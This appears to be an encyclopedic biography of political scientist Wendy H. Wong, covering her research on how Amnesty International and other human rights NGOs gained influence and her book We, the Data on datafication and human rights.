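# Wendy H. Wong: from the study of human rights NGOs to data governance

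## Education, university posts and fields of study

Wendy H. Wong is a political scientist at the Okanagan campus of the University of British Columbia (UBC), in Kelowna, Canada. Until about 2020 she wrote mostly about human rights organisations, especially why a few, such as Amnesty International, change what governments do while many others have little effect. Since then her main subject has been data and artificial intelligence. She argues that collecting data about people is a human rights question, and that rules on collection are a neglected way of making AI safe. Human rights organisations and technology companies are both private bodies that shape the rules other people live by, and Wong's description of her interest fits both: "who has power, why they have that power", and what follows from it.

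Amnesty is a non-governmental organisation (NGO), which usually means a private, non-profit body that works for a public cause. One that works in several countries is an international NGO, or INGO. In her doctoral dissertation, *Centralizing Principles*, Wong (2008) noted that several prominent studies of NGOs never define the term, and that "non-profit and engaged in advocacy" could include al-Qaeda. She limited her own analysis to non-violent groups.

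Human rights NGOs mostly want to establish norms, which are widely shared standards of behaviour that states and others expect one another to meet, whether or not any law requires it. In her dissertation, Wong distinguishes norms from principles. Anyone can hold a principle, and treaties contain many, but a principle counts as an international norm only when it shows in how states behave. She does not consider signing a treaty good evidence of this, because states can opt out of most parts of most human rights conventions once they feel their sovereignty or security is at stake.

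The longest list of such principles is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948 and which remains the basis of the international human rights framework. Wong sees it as a product of disagreement, though people often cite it as proof that the world once agreed on human rights. In her reading, governments could not settle which rights were the right ones, "so they included everything". This allowed anyone with enough influence to promote some rights over others, and NGOs, which had won unusual access to the UN's founding negotiations in San Francisco, were in a position to do so.

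Political scientists class all this as global governance, the making and enforcing of rules across borders by states, international bodies, NGOs and companies. In their introduction to a volume of essays on the subject, Barnett, Pevehouse and Raustiala report that scholars increasingly describe a shift from international organisations led by states to looser partnerships and networks that include NGOs, corporations and foundations. Wong has studied non-state actors throughout her career.

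### From Berkeley to Toronto

Wong reports that she received a BA in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002, and an MA (2004) and a PhD (2008) from the University of California, San Diego. In her dissertation, she examined how Amnesty International's internal structure helped it turn its principles into norms. David Lake, a scholar of international relations, chaired the committee. In the acknowledgements, Wong credits him with teaching her "how to think and act as a scholar". She also thanks another committee member, William Aceves, for helping to set up her contacts at Amnesty and for giving her a legal view of some of her questions.

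She joined the University of Toronto in 2008 and rose to full professor. From 2012 to 2017 she directed the Trudeau Centre for Peace, Conflict and Justice, part of the university's Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy. An old Munk School staff profile, *Wendy Wong*, lists her interests in those years as human rights, humanitarian work, international law, networks, social movements, and the politics of indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities, and does not include technology.

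Her next post was a Canada Research Chair in Global Governance and Civil Society. The Canadian government set up the chairs programme in 2000 and spends about $300 million a year on it, as its main means of attracting and keeping senior researchers. When the University of Toronto Department of Political Science (2019) announced the award on 17 June 2019, Wong said she hoped to build closer ties between the university and civil society groups, and to draw attention to how non-state actors shape everyday life. Wong's website dates the chair from 2018. The announcement may simply have come after the appointment, since the federal science minister had announced 346 new and renewed chairs in a single batch on 14 June 2019, according to UBC Okanagan News' *UBC Okanagan announces five new Principal’s Research Chairholders* (2020).

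Wong's turn to technology first shows in her job titles in 2020. On 26 March of that year, the new Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society named its first research leadership team (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2020). According to Lie, a computer security specialist on the same team, the institute was created with a $100 million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman to study how AI, biotechnology and other advances would affect the economy and daily life. Under its director, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, the institute set out to produce technical, regulatory and governance tools for responsible AI, and to that end it chose eight professors from law, engineering, computer science, philosophy and political science as its leads. Wong, one of two political scientists, was to study how AI forces a rethinking of humanity and human rights, and what that means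 for governing AI across borders. She held the post until 2022.

Wong described her core interest in the same way after her subject changed. The Munk School profile, the 2019 announcement and the institute's introduction of her all use the same sentence about the politics of organisation and why people choose to act collectively. Academics reuse their biographies, so this is weak evidence of continuity, but it suggests that she saw AI as a new case of a question she was already studying.

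In September 2021 the Royal Society of Canada elected Wong to its College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists, which recognises researchers fairly early in their careers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Wendy H. Wong named to Royal Society of Canada’s College* suggests that the citation was based on her NGO research. When she was elected, Wong talked about her next book, which was on datafication (the recording of everyday human activity as digital data) and became *We, the Data*.

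### The move to UBC Okanagan

It is unclear when Wong left Toronto. Her website lists her years there as 2008 to 2024 and gives 2024 as the end of her Canada Research Chair. But a biography from Lancaster House, a Canadian legal publisher, describes her as professor and Principal's Research Chair at UBC Okanagan and says *We, the Data* is forthcoming in October. MIT Press published the book in 2023, so the biography must date from before October of that year. By April 2024, UBC Okanagan had named her its Researcher of the Year for the social sciences and humanities, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Exceptional faculty members celebrated as 2024’s Researchers of the Year* (2024).

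Both accounts could be true if she kept some formal tie to Toronto, such as a period of leave, after starting in British Columbia, but this is a guess that the sources neither confirm nor rule out. She held the UBC post by the autumn of 2023, and she herself counts her Toronto years as ending in 2024. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's undated profile, *Wendy H. Wong*, still lists her Toronto professorship and chair. She is now a faculty affiliate of the institute.

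A Principal's Research Chair is the Okanagan campus's own version of a Canada Research Chair. The campus pays for the chairs from its Excellence Fund and says they are meant to recruit new faculty, keep top researchers, increase research and win international recognition. In the first round, according to UBC Okanagan News, deans applied for the chairs, two senior administrators reviewed the applications and the head of the campus approved the appointments. The chairs have two tiers, whose requirements match those of the federal programme. They last five years and can be renewed. Wong was not among the first five holders in 2020. When she moved to the campus, she exchanged a federal chair for a university one.

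She still held the post in the autumn of 2026. On 11 September, UBC News' *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026) listed her for journalists as a professor at the Okanagan campus with expertise in human rights, AI and the governance of big technology companies. On 21 October, the Canadian Defence and Security Network's *Episode 4.26* (CDSN 2026) gave both her titles and introduced her as a co-host of the network's *Battle Rhythm* podcast. The network's standing list of hosts does not include her, so that role is probably recent.

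### Research beside the books

Wong has raised more than $2.2 million for research, according to her UBC Okanagan staff profile, *Wendy H. Wong*. Several of her joint projects are based on surveys, statistics and data from many countries, although the university describes her studies as qualitative in the profile. These projects address questions that her books on NGOs leave unanswered.

One of these is whether a norm benefits people once states have accepted it. In 2019 and 2020, Wong published three articles on the health effects of UN treaties on women and children, with the political scientist Heather Smith-Cannoy, the epidemiologist Arjumand Siddiqi and others. Two appeared in *BMC Public Health*, a medical journal. One of those is about whether researchers can evaluate the health effects of a norm as widely held as the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against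 Women. The other is about whether the Convention on the Rights of the Child reduced child mortality around the world.

Health is a sensible place to look, given the doubts Wong had already raised about signatures. In her dissertation, she cited the legal scholar Oona Hathaway's observation that the states most likely to obey a human rights treaty at home may decline to join it, because joining has real consequences for them. Counting ratifications can therefore mislead about which states are committed, while the number of children who survive to age five is closer to what the treaty is meant to achieve.

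Child mortality was already falling in most of the world when the UN adopted the children's convention in 1989, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the treaty with a decline that was already under way. The study of the convention therefore uses an interrupted time series. The analyst estimates the trend before the event, extends it as a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, and looks for a departure from that forecast, either a sudden drop or a steeper decline. This method handles an existing trend well but has trouble separating the treaty's effect from that of anything else that began at about the same time. In 1990 the World Summit for Children set governments targets for cutting child deaths, so a break in the trend could reflect the treaty, the summit or both. There are also few countries to use as a comparison group, since nearly every state in the world ratified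 the convention.

A second project concerns the data used in NGO research. Scholars need to know which NGOs exist before they can generalise about them, and Bloodgood, Stroup and Wong argued in a 2021 article that the most popular sources favour larger organisations in politically open countries. To address this, they worked with Ajah, a Canadian data firm, to build the Global Register of Nonprofit Data Sources (GRNDS). For each country, the register records what information the government collects about nonprofits and how much of it the government releases, rather than listing the nonprofits themselves. Researchers can use it to see where official data are sparse. The three also recommend sources that bypass government regulators, including Twitter, Google Trends and figures from the #GivingTuesday donation campaign. These sources are biased too, towards organisations that people already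 search for and talk about.

In 2022 Bloodgood, Wong and four co-authors used the register to ask why governments differ so much. They considered a domestic influence and an international one. The domestic influence is a government's relationship with its nonprofits, which depends on factors such as regime type and the autonomy of civil society. The international influence is the spread of global norms and the increasingly similar demands that grant-makers place on the groups they fund. They found support for both, but the two work against each other. A country with few nonprofits in its public records may therefore have a small civil society, or it may have a government that prefers not to count or publish them. In the same years, Wong began to write about companies and people, where the data also depend on decisions by whoever records them.

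Wong's largest current project outside technology is Governance Constellations, funded by an Insight Grant from Canada's federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Her partners are Amanda Murdie of Georgia Tech and Allison Cuttner and Danielle Jung of Emory University. Jung belonged to Wong's writing group in San Diego and, according to the acknowledgements in Wong's dissertation, helped introduce her to the study of violent non-state groups. The EITM Institute's *Danielle Jung* describes Jung's field as legitimacy and governance in fragile environments.

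The project starts from the observation that people get much of what we call governance from sources other than the state. If a charity runs the local school and a private firm collects the rubbish, residents may be well governed in the sense that children learn and the streets are clean. A political scientist who asked only about their government would miss most of the reasons. Wong and her partners use surveys and case studies in areas including education and waste management to find out what people's judgements of governance depend on. They expect to find many factors that their discipline leaves out when it concentrates on states and formal institutions.

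They presented the theory to the American Political Science Association in 2022 as "Breaking Free from the State". A book, *Governance Constellations*, is under contract with Cornell University Press, which published Wong's two books on NGOs. The paper's title reflects some change from her early view. In 2008 she called states "the ultimate arbiters" of human rights norms, and in her account NGOs mattered because they could influence what states did. In the newer work, a non-state body can govern in its own right by providing what people need, whether or not any government changes what it does.

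## Why some human rights organisations gain influence

The Universal Declaration's thirty articles cover social security, schooling and paid holidays as well as torture and free speech, but for decades international debate about human rights focused on a handful of them. In her dissertation, Wong asked why so few became norms. Those that did were largely the four that Amnesty International campaigned for: freedom from torture (Article 5), freedom from arbitrary arrest and exile (Article 9), freedom of belief and religion (Article 18) and freedom of opinion (Article 19).

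Many scholars at the time explained an organisation's influence by the issues it campaigned on. In a well-known 1998 study of campaigns across borders, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink had observed that campaigns did better when they could show bodily harm or injustice and trace its cause, a description that fits torture well. Wong agreed that the content of a principle probably matters, but somebody has to pick the principle and hold a movement to it before governments hear much about it. She argued that an NGO is more likely to turn a principle into a norm if one part of the organisation controls the information and so decides what everyone else campaigns on.

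### How Amnesty kept to four rights

Wong drew on network theory, which treats people or offices as nodes and the contacts between them as links. Three common measures of how central a node is are degree, closeness and betweenness. Suppose ten local groups each deal only with one head office. The office has the highest degree, with ten links to each group's one. It also has the highest closeness, because it is one step from every group, while any two groups are two steps apart. Finally, it has the highest betweenness, because it is on the route between all 45 pairs of groups, so it can control what each group learns. In Wong's account, Amnesty came close to a "scale-free" network, in which a few nodes have far more links than the rest. Such networks form when joining is easy and newcomers link to nodes that already have many links.

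Joining Amnesty was easy because members needed little more than literacy and patience. Peter Benenson, a British barrister, launched Amnesty with an article in the *Observer* on 28 May 1961 about people whom governments had jailed for their non-violent beliefs. He called them prisoners of conscience. Volunteers formed groups, and each group wrote letters for three prisoners, one from the West, one from the Communist bloc and one from the Third World.

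Wong mapped the links between Amnesty's early leading figures to see who held the organisation together. She used interviews with 16 people from Amnesty's own oral history project, internal papers and published histories. Most people on the map had become involved through Benenson, who had the most links and stood between most of the others. But a founder was bound to look central, because the map mainly records how prominent members first got involved and leaves out nearly all the letter-writers.

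Benenson resigned in March 1967, after a row over alleged British government funding and his own claims that British intelligence was sabotaging Amnesty. The remaining leaders wanted to stop any one person from dominating again. Their new Statute of 1968 gave control of policy to an International Council, which represented the members, and to an elected International Executive Committee between Council meetings. The International Secretariat, the paid staff in London, was only supposed to handle administration.

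In practice the staff took over Benenson's position, because they did the research. They investigated reported prisoners, decided who counted as a prisoner of conscience and sent the cases to the groups. In the 1970s they handled some 3,000 to 5,000 cases a year, while the Executive Committee had to meet only twice a year. The Council elected a Borderline Committee to rule on doubtful cases, but the staff decided which cases were doubtful. Between 1970 and 1979 the Secretariat grew from seven people to 150. Over roughly the same period, Amnesty's membership rose from 15,000 in 30 countries to 200,000 in about 100.

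Wong has no map like Benenson's for these later years, which matter most to her argument. She infers the Secretariat's central place from the Statute, the staff numbers and the route that cases took. This is good evidence that the groups depended on London for information, but weaker evidence that London chose the principles. Amnesty began with only Articles 18 and 19, and according to a footnote, its Swedish section formally proposed adding Article 5, on torture, in 1966. The members' assembly adopted the proposal two years later, so Amnesty's most successful cause came partly from a national branch.

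Once Amnesty had taken up torture, the centre's control of information mattered a great deal. Amnesty launched its Campaign for the Abolition of Torture at the end of 1972 and brought 69 NGOs together in Paris a year later. It lobbied successfully for two UN General Assembly resolutions and helped shape the 1984 Convention against Torture, partly through friendly governments such as Sweden and the Netherlands. In 1973 it sent out its first Urgent Action, a call for immediate letters, on behalf of Luiz Basilio Rossi, a Brazilian professor whom the military regime had seized in February. The regime had released him by October, and his wife said the police had shown her piles of letters. Wong writes of the "folkloric quality" of such stories, and nobody can know when Rossi would have gone free without the letters. But Urgent Actions let individuals respond directly to bulletins from London instead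 of going through the old letter-writing groups.

### Evidence from other organisations and from sanctions

The torture convention was an achievement, but Wong does not accept a treaty as proof of a norm. The case of Amnesty alone was also not enough to establish that structure had made the difference, so she used published accounts to compare it with the Red Cross, Oxfam and the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF was decentralised out of conviction and Oxfam partly by historical accident, and Oxfam's national branches were only gradually uniting under Oxfam International. The Red Cross most resembled Amnesty. The International Committee of the Red Cross had a central position, although the federation of national societies challenged it, and the network had also spread its principles as norms.

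This pattern fits the theory, but four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. States may listen to the International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, because the Geneva Conventions give it a formal role in wartime that ordinary NGOs do not have.

Wong then looked at whether governments appealed to Amnesty's rights in areas of policy not mainly about human rights, as they should if those rights had become norms. She examined the reasons governments gave for economic sanctions between 1910 and 1999. When they cited human rights, they overwhelmingly cited Amnesty's four. She also studied three episodes in detail. Argentina under the military junta was the easiest case, since Amnesty campaigned on torture and disappearances. The others were China after the Tiananmen Square killings and South Africa, which was a hard case because the central issue was race and Amnesty had mostly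 avoided confronting apartheid.

Wong used sanctions again in her first book, *Internal Affairs* (2012). Heiss and Johnson (2016) report in *Internal, Interactive, and Institutional Factors* that she found basic human rights had been the main motive for nearly half of all sanctions since the 1980s. Sanctions are a better sign of commitment than a signature on a treaty, because they usually reduce the sender's trade. But Heiss and Johnson think the measure misses a good deal, since business interests and political opponents often block sanctions that a government wants to impose. They also object that Wong never connects particular sanctions with the actions of particular NGOs.

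That missing connection is a serious problem. According to Wong's own history of the UDHR, the United States and Britain had converged on civil and political rights by the late 1940s, before Amnesty existed, as part of their contest with communism. The United States went on to impose more sanctions than any other country, and it could have cited these rights without prompting from letter-writers. The sanctions data are good evidence that the four rights prevailed, but much weaker evidence of how far Amnesty was responsible.

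### What to centralise and what to leave to members

Wong's dissertation had already described Amnesty as combining centralised information with decentralised action. *Internal Affairs* turns this into a general rule about agenda-setting, deciding which issues and demands an organisation will press. Wong divides agenda-setting into three powers. Proposal power, in Heiss and Johnson's summary, is the ability to put something forward for others in the organisation to consider. Enforcement power is the ability to veto and make people comply. Implementation power is the ability to carry out the agenda. Wong argues that NGOs do best when they centralise proposal and enforcement and decentralise implementation.

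Quarter (2014), who reviewed the book and taught at Wong's university, explains the reasoning. A central office that can propose and veto gives the organisation one coherent message, and it can stop a branch from using the organisation's name if the branch strays. But a tactic that works in one culture may fail in another, so local members should choose how to campaign. They are also likely to work harder if they make some of the decisions. At Amnesty, London decided which prisoners qualified and supplied the facts about them, while local groups did the writing, paid dues and raised funds. Members could not choose to have Amnesty campaign for housing or wages, because those rights were not on the list.

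The book covers seven organisations: Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross, MSF, Oxfam International, Anti-Slavery International and the International League of Human Rights. Anti-Slavery International is one of the weaker ones, with little political influence of its own, even though hardly anyone defends slavery in public and the norm it campaigns for is one of the strongest there is. Wong uses it to distinguish a norm's prominence from an organisation's. Amnesty, by contrast, can be influential even where its demands offend local norms.

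The example suggests that a good cause is not enough to make an NGO powerful. It also limits how much influence Wong can attribute to an NGO's structure, because the norm against slavery has stayed strong even though the NGO that specialises in opposing slavery has been weak. A powerful NGO may matter most while states are still arguing over whether to accept a principle.

Quarter strongly recommends the book, but he finds it "not completely clear" why Wong chose these seven organisations and wants the theory tested on a broader sample. Heiss and Johnson criticise the selection more strongly. Amnesty's success prompted the study and informed the theory, and most of the book then tests the theory on Amnesty, covering the other organisations fairly briefly. They add that an NGO could have exactly the structure Wong recommends and still fail because of its staff, its donors or the laws of the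 countries where it works. A better test would include such failures, but a sample of famous organisations is unlikely to contain many.

Newer organisations would make useful additional cases because some of them give away the power that Wong would keep at the centre. Greenpeace encourages members to start their own online petitions. Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future invite people to set up local chapters and organise actions under a shared name (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*). If Wong is right, these groups should find it harder to keep to one message, and governments should find them easier to ignore. But central control may have mattered more when information about prisoners was scarce and reached members on case sheets from London.

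### Central control and the global South

If an office in London chooses which rights to press, people elsewhere don't get to make that choice. All the NGOs in *Internal Affairs* have their headquarters in the global North, as a review quoted by the books website 49th Shelf points out. In 1990 the legal scholar Philip Alston complained, in a passage that Wong cites, that Amnesty was spreading a "partial" conception of human rights that reflected little more than its own mandate. Amnesty did not fundamentally widen that mandate until 2001.

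Amnesty later set up regional hubs to bring its work closer to the people it was meant to help. In openDemocracy's *A time for change?*, Wong called this admirable but warned that it could undo what had made Amnesty effective. Keeping nearly all the research in London had made its reports consistent and helped it coordinate the campaign against torture. She made a similar argument about coalitions. The campaign to ban landmines was inclusive, but its leading INGOs set a clear agenda. The Arms Trade Treaty made little progress until a coalition called Control Arms gave its supporters common aims.

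Wong took the critics seriously, writing that "Effectiveness at the expense of representation is unsustainable in the long run." She proposed an explicit division of labour. Western INGOs would keep the structures they had built for worldwide campaigns aimed at state leaders, while groups in developing countries would contribute their contacts, their legitimacy and their expertise on the issues that affect them most. The two would coordinate without either having to remodel itself on the other.

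This leaves the critics' main question open. In the same article, Wong reports that people in the global South ask why they are always on "the receiving end, rather than the deciding end". If Western INGOs keep proposing and enforcing the agenda, Southern groups are left to implement it, which is roughly what *Internal Affairs* recommends for local members. A division of labour also assumes that both sides want the same thing. Hall and colleagues report that organised working children in Bolivia persuaded policymakers to lower the minimum age of employment, in defiance of international treaty standards. Sharing out tasks cannot settle such a disagreement between local groups and an INGO that campaigns for those standards.

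Later events partly support Wong's caution about moving staff out of London. In 2020 the Indian government froze Amnesty's bank accounts, which forced it to halt its work in India. A local office is within reach of the government it criticises, but so are the independent local groups that would do much of the work under Wong's alternative, and many of those groups have fewer allies abroad.

### Why leading organisations ask for less

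*The Authority Trap* (2017), which Wong wrote with the political scientist Sarah Stroup, examines what happens to INGOs that succeed. Stroup and Wong define authority as the deference an INGO receives from those it tries to influence. INGOs need deference because they have few other sources of power. Schmitz observes in *International NGOs* (2020) that they have no armies, little money compared with states or corporations, and usually no formal status in world affairs. They have to convince several audiences that they behave properly and serve the public.

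Those audiences include states, corporations, the general public and other INGOs, according to a summary of the book in Political Science Now's *Theme Panel*. The more audiences defer to an INGO, the more authority it has, and most have very little. According to Stroup's page at Middlebury College, only "a select few" win deference from several audiences. Competition for attention and money must be part of the reason. Another reason is probably that the audiences want different things, so a protest that impresses other activists may put off a minister or a company.

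Deference is hard to measure because a government that does what an INGO asks may have wanted to do it anyway, especially if the INGO asks only for things the government can accept. Claims to authority are easier to study, though making them does not guarantee deference. In a later article, which the Munk School's *The Stories They Tell* (2021) summarises, Wong and her co-authors looked at how INGOs present themselves in their mission statements. They identified five grounds on which INGOs claim authority: accountability, representativeness, effectiveness, legality and universal morality.

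Stroup and Wong argue that authority traps INGOs by making them cautious. The more audiences defer to an INGO, the more it could lose by proposing radical change. Leading INGOs therefore often settle for small steps, while obscure ones risk less by asking for more.

An episode in Wong's dissertation shows how this pressure can work, although she tells the story to explain Benenson's fall. In 1966 Amnesty had close ties to Britain's Labour government. Its Swedish section sent an observer to Aden, which Britain then ruled, and he reported torture in British interrogation camps. Amnesty's leaders in London tried to make a deal to withhold the report if the government dealt with the abuses. The talks failed, the Swedish section made the findings public, and Amnesty then lost the British government's support. If the leaders in London had held the full enforcement power that Wong later recommended,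 they might have kept the report quiet for longer.

Funding is a rival explanation for moderation. In her own earlier book, *Borders Among Activists* (2012), Stroup compared two large aid organisations that worked in Iraq during the occupation. CARE USA, which received American government grants, stayed relatively quiet about the war. Oxfam relied more on private donations and publicly opposed the war. Heiss and Johnson, who recount the comparison, attribute the difference to funding. Both organisations were prominent, so authority alone would not explain why only one spoke out. Hall and colleagues cite *The Authority Trap* as part of the evidence that NGOs tend to moderate their demands when they adopt business methods to secure funds and legitimacy.

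The cause could also run the other way, with governments and companies deferring to certain INGOs because their demands were modest from the start. Ruling this out would require following the same organisations before and after they became prominent. Amnesty kept to its four rights for more than thirty years, perhaps because a strong centre resisted pressure to expand, or perhaps because it feared upsetting audiences that knew and trusted it for those rights.

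Some campaigners now avoid depending on official audiences. Hall and colleagues count more than twenty permanent digital advocacy organisations with over 18 million members worldwide, including MoveOn in the United States and GetUp in Australia. These organisations mobilise their members to pressure national politicians rather than seeking access to international organisations. That should leave them freer to make radical demands, but they still have to please their members, and they test their messages to find out which campaigns members like best.

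## We, the Data: why data about people raise human rights questions

Digital campaigners can test messages on their members because their systems record what each member opens, clicks and signs. Companies and governments keep similar records on almost everyone, and Wong's *We, the Data* (2023) is about these records. She argues that they change what it is like to be human, and that people can therefore claim, as a human right, a say in how others make and use them.

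In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *We, the Data* (2023), an interview published that October, Wong traced the book to a conversation with a former adviser about what AI was doing to human life. She had also started to feel uneasy about people sharing personal information online, though she could not say exactly what troubled her. When she began reading about AI, she said, "it scared me". Technologists often left out the social and political consequences completely. Her own discipline, political science, was relatively silent on the subject, she said in UBC Okanagan News' *UBCO professor’s book wins Balsillie Prize for Public Policy* (2024). She developed the book's core ideas and first drafts at the institute, which supported the book early on, while she was one of its research leads.

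### Why data are hard to escape

Wong dates the rapid growth of datafication, the recording of daily life as digital data, to the mid-2000s. Unlike railways and electricity, which also changed societies, datafication creates a record of nearly everything each person does.

She calls data about people "sticky", like gum on a shoe, for four reasons. Most of the data record mundane acts that people can hardly avoid, such as walking, sleeping, taking the bus or making typing errors. The data are effectively permanent, because nobody outside a company can check that it has deleted them. Collectors link the data by selling, sharing and pooling them, so a record made for one purpose often serves another. Finally, the person who acts and whoever wants a record of the act create the data together.

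Records that seem dull on their own can become revealing when they are linked. In a passage that Poon (2024) quotes in *On data’s ‘practical immortality’*, Wong reports that by 2016 researchers could use location data from as few as two apps to identify a person, along with their age, gender and ethnicity. She therefore sees little point in debating whether a detail, such as how someone shakes a computer mouse while thinking, is "personal" enough to protect.

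Wong calls the joint making of data "co-creation" and uses the idea to reject the phrase "my data". Data about a person would not exist without both that person and the collector, so neither has a full claim to it. There may be clear harm even when no one clearly owns the data. In Applause's podcast interview *Human Rights in the Data Age*, she adds that friends create data about a person whenever they post a photograph of them, and that companies value data mostly in bulk, for what it shows about similar people. She also thinks a property right would reduce the issue to money, when datafication has changed social and political relationships as well.

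Joint creation does not rule out ownership, however. Co-authors can share a copyright, and a photographer normally owns the copyright in a portrait even though the portrait required a sitter. Wong's argument does show that people don't own data just because the data came from them. It does not establish what collectors owe them instead, and Wong turns to human rights to answer that question.

### Four values instead of a list of rights

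René Cassin, one of the drafters of the Universal Declaration, pictured it as a portico, or columned porch, resting on liberty, dignity, equality and brotherhood. Wong starts from these four values, renaming liberty "autonomy" and brotherhood "community". She chose not to go through the declaration article by article and ask how data affect each right, because the effects may change as AI advances.

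She doubts that simple definitions can capture these values, but she gives a rough sense of each. Autonomy means making choices and acting on them freely. Dignity is a person's worth, both in how they feel about themselves and in how others treat them. Equality means that people are treated without discrimination and to at least a certain standard. Community refers to social ties and membership.

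This account describes more agreement in 1948 than Wong's earlier work does, which treats the declaration as a product of disagreement. Both can be true if the drafters accepted the four values because they were broad enough to suit everybody, but such broad values are less likely to settle an argument.

Wong thinks critics of datafication rely too heavily on privacy. People who believe they have done nothing wrong, or who like well-chosen advertisements, can answer a complaint about privacy with "So what?" "Private" is also a poor description of some data. It is odd to call a face private when people show theirs to strangers all day, but facial recognition can still restrict their choices or expose them to discrimination. Wong also says in The Creative Process' *Does privacy exist anymore?* that once collecting data has violated autonomy and dignity, "you can't just go back and fix that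 by making it private".

Wong mainly criticises the North American idea of privacy as a barrier that keeps other people out. Some scholars define privacy more broadly. Helen Nissenbaum, for example, holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from, as when a doctor's notes reach an employer. On that definition, many of Wong's examples are privacy violations after all. Her criticism of laws built on individual consent is stronger. She points out that these laws generally do not cover data from which a company has removed the names, although those data still come from people.

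Laws and companies usually call the people in the data "data subjects". In political science, a subject, unlike a citizen, has no part in making the rules. But nobody is a citizen of a corporation, and not everyone can afford to be a shareholder, so Wong settles on "data stakeholders", people with an interest in how others collect and use data about them and a right to act on that interest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already lets data subjects demand copies of their data and sometimes have them erased. But people mostly use these rights individually, after a company has decided what to collect, and Wong wants them to help set the terms for collecting and using data.

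### Doorbells and rental records

Her main example is the Ring video doorbell, which films whoever is at the door and lets the owner answer by phone. Wong imagines a family called the Madeups, who live on a busy city street near bars and shops. After neighbours complain about stolen parcels, the Madeups set the camera to film more of the street. They also share footage through Neighbors, Ring's neighbourhood-watch app.

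Then the mother, Claire, counts fifty video doorbells on the ten-minute walk to the grocery shop. Homeowners decide whether to record, but most of the people their doorbells film did not install one. They are children on their way home, customers of the local bars, and people who have to walk or take public transport to work, and many of them have no other route.

Her husband, Jason, answers that the family is doing nothing wrong and that their children's safety matters more. Corey, one of their teenage twins, wants to disable the camera on principle. The other, Jack, says this would leave them with a very expensive doorbell and would not stop the neighbours. Each household may have a good reason for its camera, but together they have put the whole street under surveillance.

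Owners do not fully control the footage either. When Wong wrote, Ring had partnerships with at least 1,800 American law enforcement agencies. In some, police had promoted Ring's products, and a portal had let officers ask owners directly for footage without a warrant. After criticism, in 2021 Ring began requiring police to post their requests publicly on Neighbors. If an owner refused, police could still obtain the footage from Ring with a warrant. Ring dropped the public request tool in January 2024 but introduced a new request tool in 2025 with Axon, which sells equipment and software to police forces.

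Wong concludes that technologies like this, which sometimes feel wrong, "are indeed wrong", but her story does not establish this. Jason's case depends on whether the cameras reduce theft, and neither parent has any evidence either way. The story does show that the owner's consent cannot replace the consent of the people on the pavement, which is a problem for any law that relies on consent.

The case of Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two, shows how sticky data can harm people. She had won a place in a housing programme, but when she went to collect her key, staff told her they had changed their minds. A report from RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, showed a battery conviction from when she was eighteen. She had understood that community service and six months' probation would clear it from her record. According to Wong, the courts had expunged it, but this did not remove it from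 other databases. Aldaco lost the home and then lost her lawsuit against RentGrow.

Samantha Johnson was looking for a flat in Oregon in 2018 when automated reports linked her to burglary, drug dealing and many other offences. The software had merged her records with those of five other women, one of whom was in jail at the time. Johnson persuaded a landlord that the record was not hers, and got a home.

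Wong uses the contrast to argue that stickiness affects people unequally, depending on race, class, occupation and their ability to get a hearing in person. This is plausible, but the two cases are weak evidence for it because the errors were of different kinds. Johnson could prove that the report described other people, whereas Aldaco's report described something she had done, so she needed the programme to overlook it. Stricter rules on matching names would have helped Johnson without an appeal to dignity. Aldaco's case suits Wong's purposes better because it raises the question of when a person should be free of an old mistake.

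### Faces, the dead and Meta's Oversight Board

Wong objects to some uses of facial recognition, but she told Applause that it could also serve purposes that benefit society. The technology converts a face into data, which software compares with other data to identify the person or guess things about them. Researchers have found racial and gender bias in its use, which makes it a problem of equality. Wong also objects on grounds of autonomy and dignity when the authorities use it to target particular populations or treat a poor match as evidence.

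Using data about the dead raises a stranger problem, because they can no longer object. In 2016 James Vlahos built a chatbot, the Dadbot, from 91,970 of his dying father's words, with his father's permission. In 2020 Kim Kardashian saw a hologram of her father, Robert, praising her husband, Kanye West. Robert had died in 2003, before the couple married, so he cannot have approved the speech.

Permission matters to Wong because people choose how to present themselves. They talk differently to friends and to the police, and a copy of them built from everything they ever said or did takes that choice away. Lawyers now write "digital assets" into wills, but Wong finds the wording vague because it may cover the password to an account but not the data a company gathered from years of use.

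Wong's chapter on Meta, formerly Facebook, is about who makes the rules. The company set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions on which posts to remove or restore. The board applies human rights standards, above all freedom of expression, which people usually expect governments to protect. In her short summary of *We, the Data*, Wong defines governing as setting rules and finding ways to enforce them, and notes that Meta's platforms reach more than three billion people. States have the main legal duties on human rights, while companies have a weaker responsibility to respect them.

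She cited the threat by Google and Facebook to block news in Canada, during a dispute over paying publishers, as an example of this power. Meta carried out its threat in August 2023, and Google reached a deal with the government that November. The Oversight Board is better evidence that companies govern speech than that they govern data, since it rules on what people post and not on what Meta records about them.

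Wong's four broad values cannot settle cases like these because she does not rank them. People can use the values to identify what they stand to lose in a trade-off, but not to decide how to make it. Jason Madeup can appeal to community as easily as Claire can, since he wants neighbours to look out for one another and she wants a street where nobody feels watched. Wong comes closest to addressing this in her remark to Applause that "the whole book is about trade-offs". Asked how to protect the dead, she suggested collecting less data or limiting how long companies may keep it, but did not choose between the options.

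Courts that apply human rights law often handle such conflicts with a proportionality test. They ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether something milder would achieve it, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Such a test might use Wong's values as the list of harms to consider, and allow a camera that films the doorstep but not the pavement. Wong herself calls human rights "far from a silver bullet" and offers the values only as a focal point for people who want to make demands. In a later lecture, reported in Carleton University's *political science hosts prof wendy h wong*, she said that they still give guidance and called on citizens to "govern the governors".

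### Organising people who do not know their group

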